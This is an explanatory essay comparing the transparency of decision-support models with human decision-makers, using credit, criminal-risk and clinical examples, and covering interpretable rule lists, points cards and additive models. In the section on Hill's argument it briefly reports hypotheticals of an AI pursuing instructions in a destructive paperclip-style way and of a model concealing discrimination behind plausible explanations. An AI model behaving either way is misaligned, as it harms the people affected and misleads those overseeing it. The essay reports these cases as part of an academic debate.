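# Can decision-support models be made more transparent than human reasoning?

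## What it means for a decision's reasons to be transparent

A decision is transparent to the extent that people other than its maker can find out why it came out as it did. People have long asked for transparency from judges, doctors and loan officers. They now also ask for it from decision-support models, which are computer models whose scores, classifications or recommendations inform or replace a person's decision about a case.

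Credit is the oldest and best documented use. In Austria, a mobile telephone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her creditworthiness as too low. The dispute led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). In medicine, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a clinician who reads an explanation of a model's proposed diagnosis to see whether the diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. If the explanation is wrong, the clinician may trust the diagnosis for the wrong reasons. In the US justice system, judges and parole boards consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a person will be arrested after release. It uses more than 130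 factors, but the seriousness of the current crime is not one of them, and Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, suspects that many judges do not know this.

Rudin uses "black box" both for a model too complicated for anyone to understand and for one that a company keeps secret. Publishing the model solves only the second problem, and a secret model may turn out to be quite simple. Here, an opaque model is one too large or tangled for a person to follow from input to output, even with full access to it. Its opposite is an interpretable model, whose whole decision rule a person can read and follow.

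### A loan refusal with a known rule

Suppose a lender's model uses three yes-or-no facts about each applicant. It approves the loan if income is high, or if debt is low and there are no missed payments. Of the eight possible profiles, the model approves five.

| Income | Debt | Missed payments | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | None | Approve |
| High | Low | Some | Approve |
| High | High | None | Approve |
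| High | High | Some | Approve |
| Ordinary | Low | None | Approve |
| Ordinary | Low | Some | Refuse |
| **Ordinary** | **High** | **None** | **Refuse** |
| Ordinary | High | Some | Refuse |

The applicant in bold has ordinary income, high debt and no missed payments, and the model rejects the loan application. Income and debt together led to the rejection, and either high income or low debt would have reversed it. The clean payment record made no difference, because the model rejects applicants with ordinary income and high debt whether or not they have missed payments.

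Real credit models have more inputs and usually produce a score, but the small model's rule is known, so anyone can check whether an explanation of the refusal is right. Nobody can do that directly for an opaque model. Researchers use indirect tests instead, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these rely on different assumptions, so their results can vary with the task and the model.

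### Causes, justifications and rules

Someone who asks for "the reason" for the refusal may want its cause, which is ordinary income and high debt, or a justification, such as that applicants of this sort default too often for the loan to be worth making. That justification is a claim about borrowers, and it could be false even though the model did refuse because of income and debt. Miller (2017) makes the same distinction in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, where a justification explains why a decision is good but not necessarily how anyone reached it.

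The reasons that would justify a person's decision can differ widely from the reasons that motivate it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. Reducing childhood obesity may be a good reason for the tax, but the government actually introduces it because certain ministers hold stock in a maker of low-sugar alternatives. Philosophers call the first kind of reason "normative" and the second "motivating". Many add a third kind, "explanatory" reasons, for cases like Othello's. His motivating reason for killing Desdemona is her infidelity, but since that never happened, his belief in it is what explains the killing.

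*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) leaves open which of these an account of a model should supply. Motivating reasons are hard to attribute to a model because they seem to require a mind that takes something to count in favour of acting. Causes are a fairer basis for comparing a loan officer's refusal with a model's, since both refusals have causes whether or not the model has motives.

Lawyers often use "reason" in another sense, to mean the rule that a case falls under. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) cites the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's observation that someone who gives a reason for a decision typically states a rule broader than the decision. A lender who says "We refused you because your debt is high" is committed to refusing everyone with debt that high. In this example, the lender doesn't follow that rule, because the model lends to high earners with the same debt. A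 loan officer can also cite a policy that does cover the case when the actual cause of the refusal was dislike of the applicant. There is less room for this when a model decides alone, because the rule it computes produces the decision, although the lender's published policy may still be a different rule.

### Faithful, plausible, or merely a good match

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it states which factors produced the decision and how, and plausible to the degree that people find it convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) warns against conflating the two, and a recent survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), still treats them as separate properties to evaluate.

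An explanation can be plausible without being faithful to the model's actual reasons. If a lender tells the refused applicant that they had spent too little time in their current job, they will probably accept the explanation, but it is wholly unfaithful because the model has no information about jobs. A faithful explanation can also seem implausible. US regulators require lenders to disclose the actual reasons for a refusal even where an applicant may not see how they bear on creditworthiness. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the credit rules, gives the example "age of automobile", which an applicant may think absurd even when it is perfectly faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that where an explanation has legal consequences, the plausible but unfaithful kind may be the worst. This makes sense because such an explanation gives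 nobody cause to look further.

Partial truths, such as explaining a loan refusal with "your debt is high", are harder to classify. One common test of faithfulness removes the factors that an explanation names and checks whether the model's support for the decision falls. This explanation passes, because the applicant would have been approved with low debt. Another test keeps only the named factors and checks whether the decision still stands. The explanation fails this test, because a high earner with the same debt gets the loan. Shanklin and colleagues show that accepted tests of this sort can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They attribute this to the explanations, which seldom make clear whether a factor was necessary for the decision or sufficient for it.

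*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets a more demanding standard, requiring a faithful explanation to identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they relate. "Your debt is high" does not meet that standard, but "your income was not high and your debt was not low; either change would have been enough" does. Barez and colleagues would also like the reasoning to be sound, but they grant that faithfulness does not strictly require it, since a model can reason badly. That seems right, because a faithful account of a bad decision should show what is bad about it.

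Fidelity is a narrower notion. Many explanations of opaque models use a simpler stand-in, and fidelity measures how closely the stand-in reproduces the model's outputs. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) makes explicit that the comparison is with the model, not with the world. If a lender's model rejects people who would have repaid, a stand-in must reject the same people to score perfectly. A stand-in can also match a model closely without capturing what makes the model accurate. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), simple linear stand-ins closely matched neural networks but predicted the real outcomes less well than the networks did, and in some cases less well than a linear model fitted directly to the data.

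Fidelity doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. Suppose that in the lender's files, everyone with a high income holds a premium bank card, and nobody else does. A stand-in that replaces "income is high" with "holds a premium card" will match the model on every file. Its explanation of the refusal would mention the missing card, but getting one wouldn't help the applicant, because the model uses income.

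Rudin argues that something like this happened with COMPAS. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a stand-in like the linear model can use race to approximate the scores of a model that doesn't use it. Rudin's point is that the stand-in can't show whether COMPAS depends on race, and she does not claim to know that it doesn't.

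How well an explanation matches a model also depends on which inputs it covers. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour on all inputs, while a local explanation accounts for one decision. Simple stand-ins for the model work better as local explanations because they have less behaviour to reproduce. For example, the stand-in "approve if income is high or debt is low" agrees with the lender's model on the refused applicant and on all three profiles that differ from that applicant's in a single fact. It also points to the right two factors. Its only mistake across all eight profiles is to approve people with ordinary income, low debt and some missed payments, whom the model refuses. It is therefore a good local explanation of this refusal but an imperfect global explanation of the model.

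A high average can hide the opposite fault, which is weaker agreement near the case being explained. In an experiment in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026), a local stand-in agreed well with its model across the surrounding region but markedly less well close to the case it was meant to explain. The average was still high because most of the test cases lay further out.

### Predicting the next case

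A practical way to test an explanation is to see what someone can do with it. One such test is simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict a decision-maker's output on a new case, whether or not that output is correct. In *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), people tried to predict the output of a model that identifies birds, and a prediction counted as a success if it matched the model's choice, even when the model had the wrong bird.

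*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) distinguishes two forms of the test. In forward simulation, the observer gets an input with its explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the observer gets an input with its output and explanation, and predicts the output for a changed input. Someone told only that the refused applicant's debt was too high will wrongly predict that the model would refuse a high earner with the same debt.

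Scores on such tests need a baseline, because an observer who knows nothing can get five of the eight loan profiles right by always guessing "approve". This is why studies such as *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) test people both before and after they see the explanations. Even a real improvement does not prove that an explanation is faithful, since the premium-card rule would let an observer predict every decision in the lender's files.

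### A yardstick for people and models

No single property is enough, then. Four questions cover most of what people want from a transparent decision, and they apply equally to a loan officer and to a model:

1. Does the account name the real factors?
2. Does it omit any that mattered?
3. Can an outsider check it?
4. Can someone use it to predict the next case?

US credit law already imposes the demands about real and omitted factors. Under the CFPB comment, a lender's stated reasons must accurately describe the factors it considered or scored. If a scoring system made the decision, the lender may not leave out any principal reason. If a person made it, the reasons must relate to what that person actually reviewed in the applicant's record. The lender need not say how or why a factor counted, so a notice that read "income; amount of debt" could satisfy the law without telling the applicant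 that a change in either would have been enough to change the decision. The CFPB withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, but according to Shanklin and colleagues the underlying duties still apply.

The Austrian case depended on whether the customer could check the information she was given. Dun & Bradstreet gave her information, including her score, that showed very good credit standing, but the actual profiling treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The Austrian court asked what a right to information is worth if a company can supply false information without the customer being able to find out. The court's expert wanted the company to hand over the customer's data, the formula, the value given to each factor, and a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

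The CJEU held that the customer had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied". It also held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is sufficient, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The outsider who checks the company's reasons may therefore have to be an official.

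### Where the views divide

Rudin argues that lenders and courts should use interpretable models from the start, so that the model itself is the explanation. The main objection is that interpretable models predict less accurately. Rudin calls this trade-off a myth for data made up of meaningful facts like income and debt, and reports never having found a high-stakes problem that required an opaque model.

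Others keep the opaque model and explain its output afterwards, either with a stand-in model or with feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share in the output. Researchers disagree about how faithful these explanations can be. Rudin argues that a perfectly faithful explanation would be identical to the original model, so the original would be unnecessary.

A third approach is to give the person a counterfactual explanation, which describes a small change to the inputs that would have changed the decision, such as "we would have approved you if your debt had been low". The CJEU press release mentions this form as possibly appropriate. Counterfactual explanations are short and useful, but they leave most of the rule undisclosed, so people disagree about whether they are enough.

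Language models can produce a page of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Barez and colleagues argue that this reasoning can't serve as an explanation without further checks, and found that about a fifth of 1,000 recent papers on the technique rely on it as one. In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) accepts much of Rudin's criticism of after-the-fact explanation, but thinks that Rudin's remedy of using interpretable models instead is no longer workable in many fields, because a decision tree can't replace a language model. Leonelli proposes making the language model work through a readable network of stated assumptions and probabilities, though how to translate between the two remains unsolved.

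A disagreement about how well people know their own reasons underlies all of these. Models have a high standard to meet if loan officers, doctors and judges know their reasons well. But if these people often don't, a model's explanation could tell the refused applicant more than a person's sincere answer would, even if the explanation has known gaps.

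## The dispute over whether people or models are harder to understand

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues that human decisions only seem more transparent than a model's. They seem so because loan officers, doctors and judges can usually say why they decided as they did. According to the paper, critics of opaque models demand a kind of explanation that no human decision-maker could supply.

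### The case for a single standard

In a 2018 report, a committee of the UK House of Lords took the view that it was unacceptable to deploy an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions, even if this meant delaying the use of neural networks. Zerilli and colleagues doubt that people meet this standard. They quote a researcher's remark that a well-dressed young applicant has a better chance of getting a loan from a human credit checker than an unshaven one, although no credit checker would give clothes as the reason. Judges publish their reasons, but a judge may first settle on a fair outcome and then search for precedents to support it. Appeal courts also seldom overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible.

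People accept the reasons other people give, and Zerilli and colleagues think they are right to. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways to explain what something does: by its physics, by its design, or by its beliefs and aims, which he called the "intentional stance". If Mary stays home on Saturday because she overspent last week and is saving for a house, those reasons explain her choice without any mention of her neurons. Zerilli and colleagues want models to be explained in the same way. A car insurer could tell a driver that frequent night trips raised her predicted risk, or that she would have qualified for the cheapest tier if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night.

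Their argument has four premises:

1. The reasons people give for their decisions often fail to describe the processes that produced them.
2. Opaque models can offer reasons of the same kind that are at least as reliable.
3. Reasons of this kind are enough to justify a person's decision.
4. Whatever is enough for a person is enough for a model that decides the same question with the same stakes.

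It follows that nobody should demand more of a model.

Zerilli and colleagues defend the fourth premise against two objections. The first is that one model can affect millions of people. They reply that a supreme court's ruling also binds everyone in a similar position, and that higher stakes call for a higher standard whether a person or a model decides. The second is that nobody can fine or dismiss a model. They reply that people need such penalties because their motives can lead them astray, and that models have no such motives. The second reply is weaker because the company that uses the model does have such motives. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) points out that decision-makers choose how opaque their algorithms are, and that opacity may help them avoid accountability.

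### Why a model may be more transparent than a person

Zerilli and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had argued that algorithms have more potential for transparency than people. In *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2020) make such a claim about discrimination, which is very hard to detect when people make the decisions. They argue that algorithms require far more specificity than human decision-making usually allows, which gives investigators more to examine. They also accept that algorithms as used today can increase the risk of discrimination.

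To build the lender's model, for example, developers must choose a set of past loans, an outcome to predict (such as default within two years), and the facts the model may use. The lender can keep a record of all three and a copy of the model. An investigator can then re-enter the refused applicant's file and get the same refusal, or change the debt from high to low and get an approval.

Nobody can rerun a loan officer's original decision with only the applicant's debt changed. An officer who sees the same file twice may remember it, and one who is asked "Would you have approved this with low debt?" can only predict their own behaviour, though the prediction may be right.

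*Beyond Explanation* (2026) argues from this difference that people should have legal rights to test algorithmic decisions that go beyond their rights over human ones. An algorithm decides thousands of cases in the same way, which produces patterns that outsiders can verify. An applicant who scores 0.73 against a threshold of 0.80 can also find out exactly which changes would close the gap. One advantage of human decision-makers is that lawyers can cross-examine them. An algorithm can't be cross-examined, so testing may be the only way to examine its decisions. Language models are a partial exception because they can answer questions about their decisions, but their answers may not be accurate.

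Kleinberg and colleagues can accept that people's stated reasons are unreliable and still challenge the fourth premise, that what is enough for a person is enough for a model. If investigators can, with little effort, run a test on a model that they could never run on a person, the limits of human explanation are a poor reason to skip it. Zerilli and colleagues can't easily dismiss this argument, since they agree that transparency is desirable.

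### Probing a model is different from understanding it

Eight tests are enough to reveal the lender's whole rule. A model that used 30 yes-or-no facts would have more than a billion possible profiles, and an investigator could test only a small fraction of them.

A shortcut is to change one fact at a time, but this can miss facts that matter only in combination. For the refused applicant, three tests are enough to find every factor that mattered. But another applicant might have ordinary income, high debt and some missed payments. Changing each fact separately suggests that only income matters, because the applicant is still refused with low debt alone or a clean payment record alone. Low debt and a clean payment record together would have led to an approval. Someone who could read the rule would see this immediately, whereas a tester has to think of changing both facts at once.

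Testing gives firm answers about the cases tested, while understanding lets people predict what will happen in untested cases. An interpretable model allows both, but either is possible without the other. An investigator could run a neural network a million times and still not know what general rule it follows. A colleague may understand a loan officer's policy well enough to predict most of the officer's decisions, but be unable to re-run any of them.

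Testing also requires access, which a lender may not want to give. *Beyond Explanation* argues that companies could allow tests without revealing their models' internal workings, and suggests that licensed representatives could run the tests in high-risk areas. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* adds that outsiders can scrutinise even an unexplainable model if they know its objectives and training data. Such disclosures could show, for instance, that a lender trained its model to predict profit instead of default, but not why the model refused a particular applicant.

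### When giving a reason changes later decisions

In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, Peters (2022) denies the second premise, that a model's reasons can always be at least as reliable as a person's. He argues that when people give a reason, they both report what happened in their heads and commit themselves to thinking and acting in line with that reason. Other people criticise them if they don't. For example, a recruiter who says they rejected one applicant for lack of experience, then ignores the same gap in another, will face complaints of inconsistency. The recruiter therefore has an incentive to make the stated reason count in future, even if it had little to do with the first rejection. Peters calls this the "regulative" function of reasons.

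Software that explains an opaque model does not change how the model makes later predictions. Peters imagines a model that predicts reoffending from ethnicity, and explanation software that attributes the predictions to age because the two are correlated in the records. The explanation will stay wrong until a programmer notices. A person who based the same prediction on ethnicity but cited age would tend to give age more weight the next time.

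Some of Peters's evidence comes from follow-ups to experiments in which researchers tricked people into defending choices they had not made. People often stuck with the choice they had defended, and in a study of political attitudes the effect remained a week later. Peters also argues that people seldom accuse each other of inconsistency, which suggests that their stated reasons are fairly reliable. This inference is weak in lending, because applicants see only their own refusals and cannot compare them with the officer's other decisions.

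The regulative effect also comes too late to help an applicant who has already been refused. Suppose a loan officer refused an applicant out of dislike but blamed the applicant's debt, and afterwards refuses everyone with high debt. The stated reason now predicts the officer's decisions well, but it is still false about the original refusal. Peters accepts that a commitment can't change the cause of a past decision. His argument therefore gives people an advantage on one part of transparency, predicting the next case, but not on another, naming the real factors behind a decision.

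Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent, particularly in fields like medicine and law where colleagues check each other's reasoning. He allows that models may be more transparent overall, and in 2022 he knew of no study that had compared how well human and model explanations predict later decisions. He compares a single person with a single model, leaving out the programmers who could correct the model or its explanations. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2024), he emphasises how similar human and AI opacity are and argues that people can trust AI-based science without full transparency.

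His practical warning is about the kind of explanation that Zerilli and colleagues recommend. When a doctor explains a prescription, patients assume that the doctor will treat similar symptoms similarly. They may assume the same of a model that produces explanations in the same style, although those explanations don't constrain its later outputs.

### When a model should meet a higher standard

The philosophers Günther and Kasirzadeh describe two kinds of situation in which they think models should be more transparent than people. The first arises when a system's design matters to the outcome, as it did in the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, which killed 189 people. The stability software on the Boeing 737 Max relied heavily on one sensor. When the sensor malfunctioned, the software pushed the plane's nose down. Engineers who want to prevent another crash need to know about this reliance on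 one sensor. An explanation in terms of beliefs and aims, such as that the software "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it, is true but leaves this out.

Günther and Kasirzadeh therefore deny the fourth premise. Engineers can often examine an algorithm's design in ways that nobody can yet examine a brain. They can also change the design, so they bear more responsibility for what the algorithm does.

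This argument is convincing for engineers and regulators, but less so for the people a decision affects. Suppose a data fault makes the lender's model treat every income as ordinary, and it refuses someone with high income and high debt. An applicant who is told "your income was not high enough" can already see that something has gone wrong. Only the lender's engineers need to know which part of the system failed. Also, engineers could follow the logic of the software in the Boeing example, whereas they can inspect every number in a large neural network and still not understand why it produced a particular output.

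The second kind of situation involves what Günther and Kasirzadeh call "proper black boxes". They imagine a neural network that detects dogs in pictures by combining pixel values. One decisive feature includes the seventh power of one pixel's value divided by the cube of another's. No ordinary belief corresponds to this feature, so there is no humanlike reason for the network's output. This directly challenges the second premise. Software could still produce an approximate explanation in everyday words, but nobody could confirm that it was faithful.

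Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that people must rely on design explanations for such models. However, a design explanation of the dog detector would contain the same unreadable formula. Publishing the design therefore won't help users who need to understand the detector's decisions, and they will have to choose a different model. Zerilli could also reply by citing his later work, which Peters quotes, where he asks only that explanations predict a model's outputs as accurately as human explanations predict human decisions. Even a proper black box could meet that standard, but experiments would have to show whether any particular one does.

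### Whether equal opacity means equal risk

Hill (2024), in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, is willing to grant that opaque models are as transparent as people, but he denies that both should meet the same standard. He thinks the hidden part of a model's process is more dangerous, because human thinking evolved slowly and works in similar ways from person to person, while opaque models develop quickly, from very different data and with different goals.

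Hill's most extreme example is an advanced AI that might turn the universe into paper clips because it had found a strange way to fulfil its instructions. No human decision-maker would do that, however poorly they understood their own motives. His more immediate concern is discrimination. He argues that human racism takes predictable forms, but an opaque model could discriminate in new ways and produce plausible explanations that conceal it.

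Hill describes human opacity as comparatively safe, which is generous given how much harm human prejudice has done. But his argument depends on people's hidden processes being more familiar than a model's, not on people being fair. Whether they are more familiar varies between models. The lender's three-fact rule is fully visible, and a modest credit-scoring formula may be less opaque than a loan officer. The argument is strongest against large models that were trained in new ways and that few people have observed for long.

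Re-running the model would only partly address Hill's concern. An investigator who suspects racial discrimination knows to compare applicants of different races. But if a model disadvantages a group that nobody has identified, the investigator may not know which facts to change. Understanding the model could then reveal a problem that years of testing had missed.

### What an explanation is for

Researchers can settle much of this dispute by measuring how often people misreport their reasons, how well explanations predict a model's outputs, and whether giving a reason makes a person's later decisions more consistent. They can't settle whether a reason is "enough" in the same way, because that depends on what the explanation is for. An applicant who wants to qualify next time may need to know only which change would lead to an approval, while a regulator looking for discrimination needs evidence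 from many decisions.

Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, argue that decision-makers owe "duties of consideration" to the people they decide about, and that using automated systems sometimes violates these duties. They regard such violations as a weighty reason against using opaque systems. On this view, a lender could wrong an applicant even if its decision was correct and its explanation sounded reasonable. A loan officer who never opened the file might wrong the applicant too, so the same duty could apply to both people and models but rule out a larger share of models than of people.

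Zerilli and colleagues allow that a stricter transparency standard for models would probably be justified if models became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people. Psychologists whose research the British Psychological Society reported argued instead that requiring more transparency from accurate but inscrutable algorithms than from less accurate people might harm social welfare. According to the society's report, this depends on clear evidence that the algorithms are more accurate in areas like hiring, healthcare and punishment. Even then, stricter transparency rules would cause this harm only if they forced people to give up a more accurate model.

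## The case for models simple enough to read

An interpretable model's decision rule is also its explanation, so the two can't differ. That is the core of Rudin's case, but part of it is about how people work with models. If a simpler model used to explain an opaque one agrees with it in 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10%, and nobody knows which cases those are. Engineers also have two models to debug when the system makes a mistake. A judge may know something that the database leaves out, such as how brutal a crime was, but can't work out how far to adjust an opaque risk score for it. Complicated models also lead to more clerical errors. If staff mistype 1% of the entries for a tool with 130 factors, such as COMPAS, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one mistake, compared with about 6% for a tool with six factors.

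Rudin says the definition of interpretability depends on the field, but it usually means restricting a model's form, for example by limiting it to a few terms or by requiring that predicted risk never fall as debt rises. She suggests that governments could forbid companies to use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs equally well. A milder rule would make companies report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives, which would force them to try building one.

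### Rule lists and small trees

A rule list is a series of if-then rules, which a person reads from the top until one applies. The lender's list is short:

1. If income is high, approve.
2. Otherwise, if debt is low and there are no missed payments, approve.
3. Otherwise, refuse.

Algorithms can learn such lists from data. One algorithm, CORELS, produced a list that predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reports that this list is as accurate as COMPAS on records from Broward County, Florida.

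A decision tree is a branching series of questions. The lender's tree starts with income, and high earners get the loan. Everyone else is asked about debt. Applicants with high debt are refused, and those with low debt are asked a last question about missed payments. Each end point is called a leaf, and this tree has four. The refused applicant reaches a leaf after two questions, and the refusal was caused by those two answers, lower income and high debt.

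To keep a tree small, an algorithm can look for the one that minimises

error rate + λ × number of leaves,

where λ is the price of a leaf. At λ = 0.01, an extra leaf has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to earn its place. Suppose that the eight loan profiles are equally common among past borrowers, and that the borrowers who repaid are exactly those the lender's rule approves. The four-leaf tree makes no errors, so its total is 4λ. A two-leaf tree that uses only income gets one profile in eight wrong, so its total is 0.125 + 2λ. At λ = 0.01 the four-leaf tree wins, by 0.04 to 0.145. At λ = 0.1 the two-leaf tree wins, by 0.325 to 0.4. The lender then has a simpler rule, but it turns away reliable borrowers with ordinary incomes, low debts and clean records.

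Finding the best tree is hard because there are so many possible trees. Older algorithms therefore add one question at a time, choosing whichever looks best at that step. This can fail, as the loan example shows. After the question about income, neither debt nor missed payments reduces the errors when added alone, so an algorithm that requires an immediate improvement would stop there, even though adding both questions would fix the remaining mistake. According to Rudin, methods that work step by step may use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. CORELS instead uses mathematical proofs to discard groups of lists that can't contain the best one, and it found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

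Some newer algorithms put the most urgent cases first. In a falling rule list, each rule covers people at lower risk than the rule above it, so a doctor can pick out the patients in most danger after one or two questions. *Falling Trees* (Babbar, Boner et al., 2026) extends the idea to trees. Along any path, the leaves nearer the top must carry the higher risks. The paper's algorithm, GRAVITree, minimises the error rate plus a penalty for each question whose answers both lead to further questions. Raising the penalty reduces branching until the tree becomes a plain list. One of the trees predicts which intensive-care patients will die, using the worst readings from their first 24 hours. On a new clinical dataset and many public ones, falling trees matched or beat falling rule lists and other interpretable models, often with fewer questions for high-risk cases.

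GRAVITree also returns every falling tree that is nearly as good as the best one, a collection called a Rashomon set. Earlier algorithms for falling rule lists returned one model per run, so a doctor who objected to a rule had to wait for another run. With the whole set, the doctor can look for a tree that makes medical sense.

### Points cards

Doctors have long used cards that assign whole-number points to a few facts. They add up the points and compare the total with a threshold. A card for the lender could give 2 points for high income, 1 for low debt and 1 for no missed payments, and the lender would approve anyone with 2 or more.

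| Debt and missed payments | Ordinary income | High income |
|---|---|---|
| Low debt, none missed | 2: approve | 4: approve |
| Low debt, some missed | 1: refuse | 3: approve |
| **High debt, none missed** | **1: refuse** | 3: approve |
| High debt, some missed | 0: refuse | 2: approve |

The card makes the same eight decisions as the lender's rule. The refused applicant has 1 point and needs one more, from either low debt or high income. The point they have comes from their clean payment record, which made no difference to the decision. A reader has to look at the threshold as well as the points to see which facts mattered.

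People usually drew up such cards by hand. The sociologist Burgess's 1928 card for predicting parole violations gave points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". Anyone who read the card could see and challenge those items, but that did not make them fair.

Rounding the weights of an ordinary statistical model tends to produce inaccurate cards. The RiskSLIM algorithm instead searches directly for whole-number points between −10 and 10. It minimises a measure of how badly the predicted risks fit the data, plus a penalty of λ for each fact that receives points. Rudin describes a colleague who spent months adding, removing and rounding items to build a medical card, then finished it with RiskSLIM's help.

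### Additive models

Real incomes come in euros, not in two categories. An additive model handles this by giving each input its own curve:

output = constant + f₁(income) + f₂(debt) + f₃(missed payments) + a few terms for pairs of inputs

A points card is an additive model in which every curve is a single step. The terms for pairs of facts capture those that matter in combination. For instance, the lender could give 1 point for high income and 1 for both low debt and no missed payments, and approve anyone with at least 1 point. For a yes-or-no outcome, a fixed formula usually then turns the sum into a probability.

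The best-known modern version is the explainable boosting machine, developed by Microsoft Research. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) describes how it learns. The algorithm fits a very small tree to the model's current errors using income alone, and adds the result to the income curve. It does the same for debt, then for missed payments, and repeats the cycle many times. It then looks for pairs of inputs that improve the predictions together. Finally, it averages the curves from several models trained on different samples of the data. Each finished curve works as a lookup table, and the amounts looked up for an applicant add up exactly to the model's output.

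Reading a model's terms can help developers check a repair. Liyanage and Thayasivam found that sex was the fourth most important input in a model that predicted income from census records. They retuned the model with a penalty for treating men and women differently, and sex dropped to tenth with almost no loss of accuracy.

These models can be close to opaque ones in accuracy. A common measure is the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On the census records, the boosting machine scored 0.928 and a leading opaque method scored 0.927. The gap was larger in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), where an opaque model scored 0.917 and an additive one scored 0.900.

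### The asthma rule

In the 1990s, a research team trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. A neural network was the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each input one weight. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the team also trained a rule-based model on the same data. It was less accurate than the network but easy to read, and one of the rules it learned was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia.

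The team asked the doctors, who thought the pattern was real. They considered asthma a serious risk, so hospitals had probably admitted pneumonia patients with asthma at once, often to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home could therefore have withheld the care that had kept these patients alive.

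The computer scientist Rich Caruana, who worked on the project, reasoned that the neural network had probably learned the same pattern. He said in a talk that even a network without the asthma problem might contain other bad patterns that the rule-based model had missed (Caruana, 2017). The team chose to deploy logistic regression instead, according to *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025).

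Caruana, Koch and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, fitted additive models to the same data, which covered 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. The asthma effect now appeared as a separate term that a developer could correct without retraining the rest of the model. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, lists similar effects for chest pain and heart disease. He also warns that jumps in a curve at round numbers almost always reflect human habits or policies. For example, a sudden change in risk at a particular age may mean that doctors treat people above that age differently.

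Tests of the neural network would have exposed the asthma effect only if someone had thought to change that input. The readable rule showed the effect to a team that wasn't looking for it, but didn't explain it. Doctors traced it to how hospitals treat patients, which no input recorded. A misleading rule that sounded sensible might have gone unquestioned. Caruana points out that the original model suits an insurer, who wants to know how many patients will die given the care they usually receive. The rule needs correcting only when doctors use the model to decide who gets that care.

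### A seizure score

Critically ill patients can have seizures with no outward sign. Hospitals detect these with continuous EEG, a long recording of the brain's electrical activity, but the monitoring takes a lot of staff time. Struck, Ustun and colleagues used RiskSLIM to build a points card for seizure risk, called 2HELPS2B, from 5,427 recordings of 4,772 patients at three US hospitals (*Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, 2017).

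The card has six items. Brief rhythmic discharges, a pattern in the EEG recording, count for 2 points. A previous seizure and four other EEG findings count for 1 point each. The predicted risk of a seizure is 1 / (1 + e^(3 − score)), where the score is the total number of points, so each additional point multiplies the predicted odds by about 2.7.

Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues then tested the card on 2,111 new patients at six centres (*Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, 2020).

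| Score | Predicted risk | Actual rate, original patients | Actual rate, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 5% | 3% | 4% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 27% | 34% | 34% |
| 3 | 50% | 52% | 55% |
| 4 | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| 5 or more | 88% | 84% | 93% |

The average gap between predicted and actual risk was 2.7% in the original study and 4.0% in the new one, both within the 5% limit the researchers had set for clinical use. The AUC fell slightly, from 0.819 to 0.804. The score from the first hour of recording worked almost as well as the one from the whole recording. Struck and colleagues therefore recommended one hour of monitoring for patients with 0 points and no previous clinical seizures, 12 hours for those with 1 point, and at least 24 hours for those with 2 or more.

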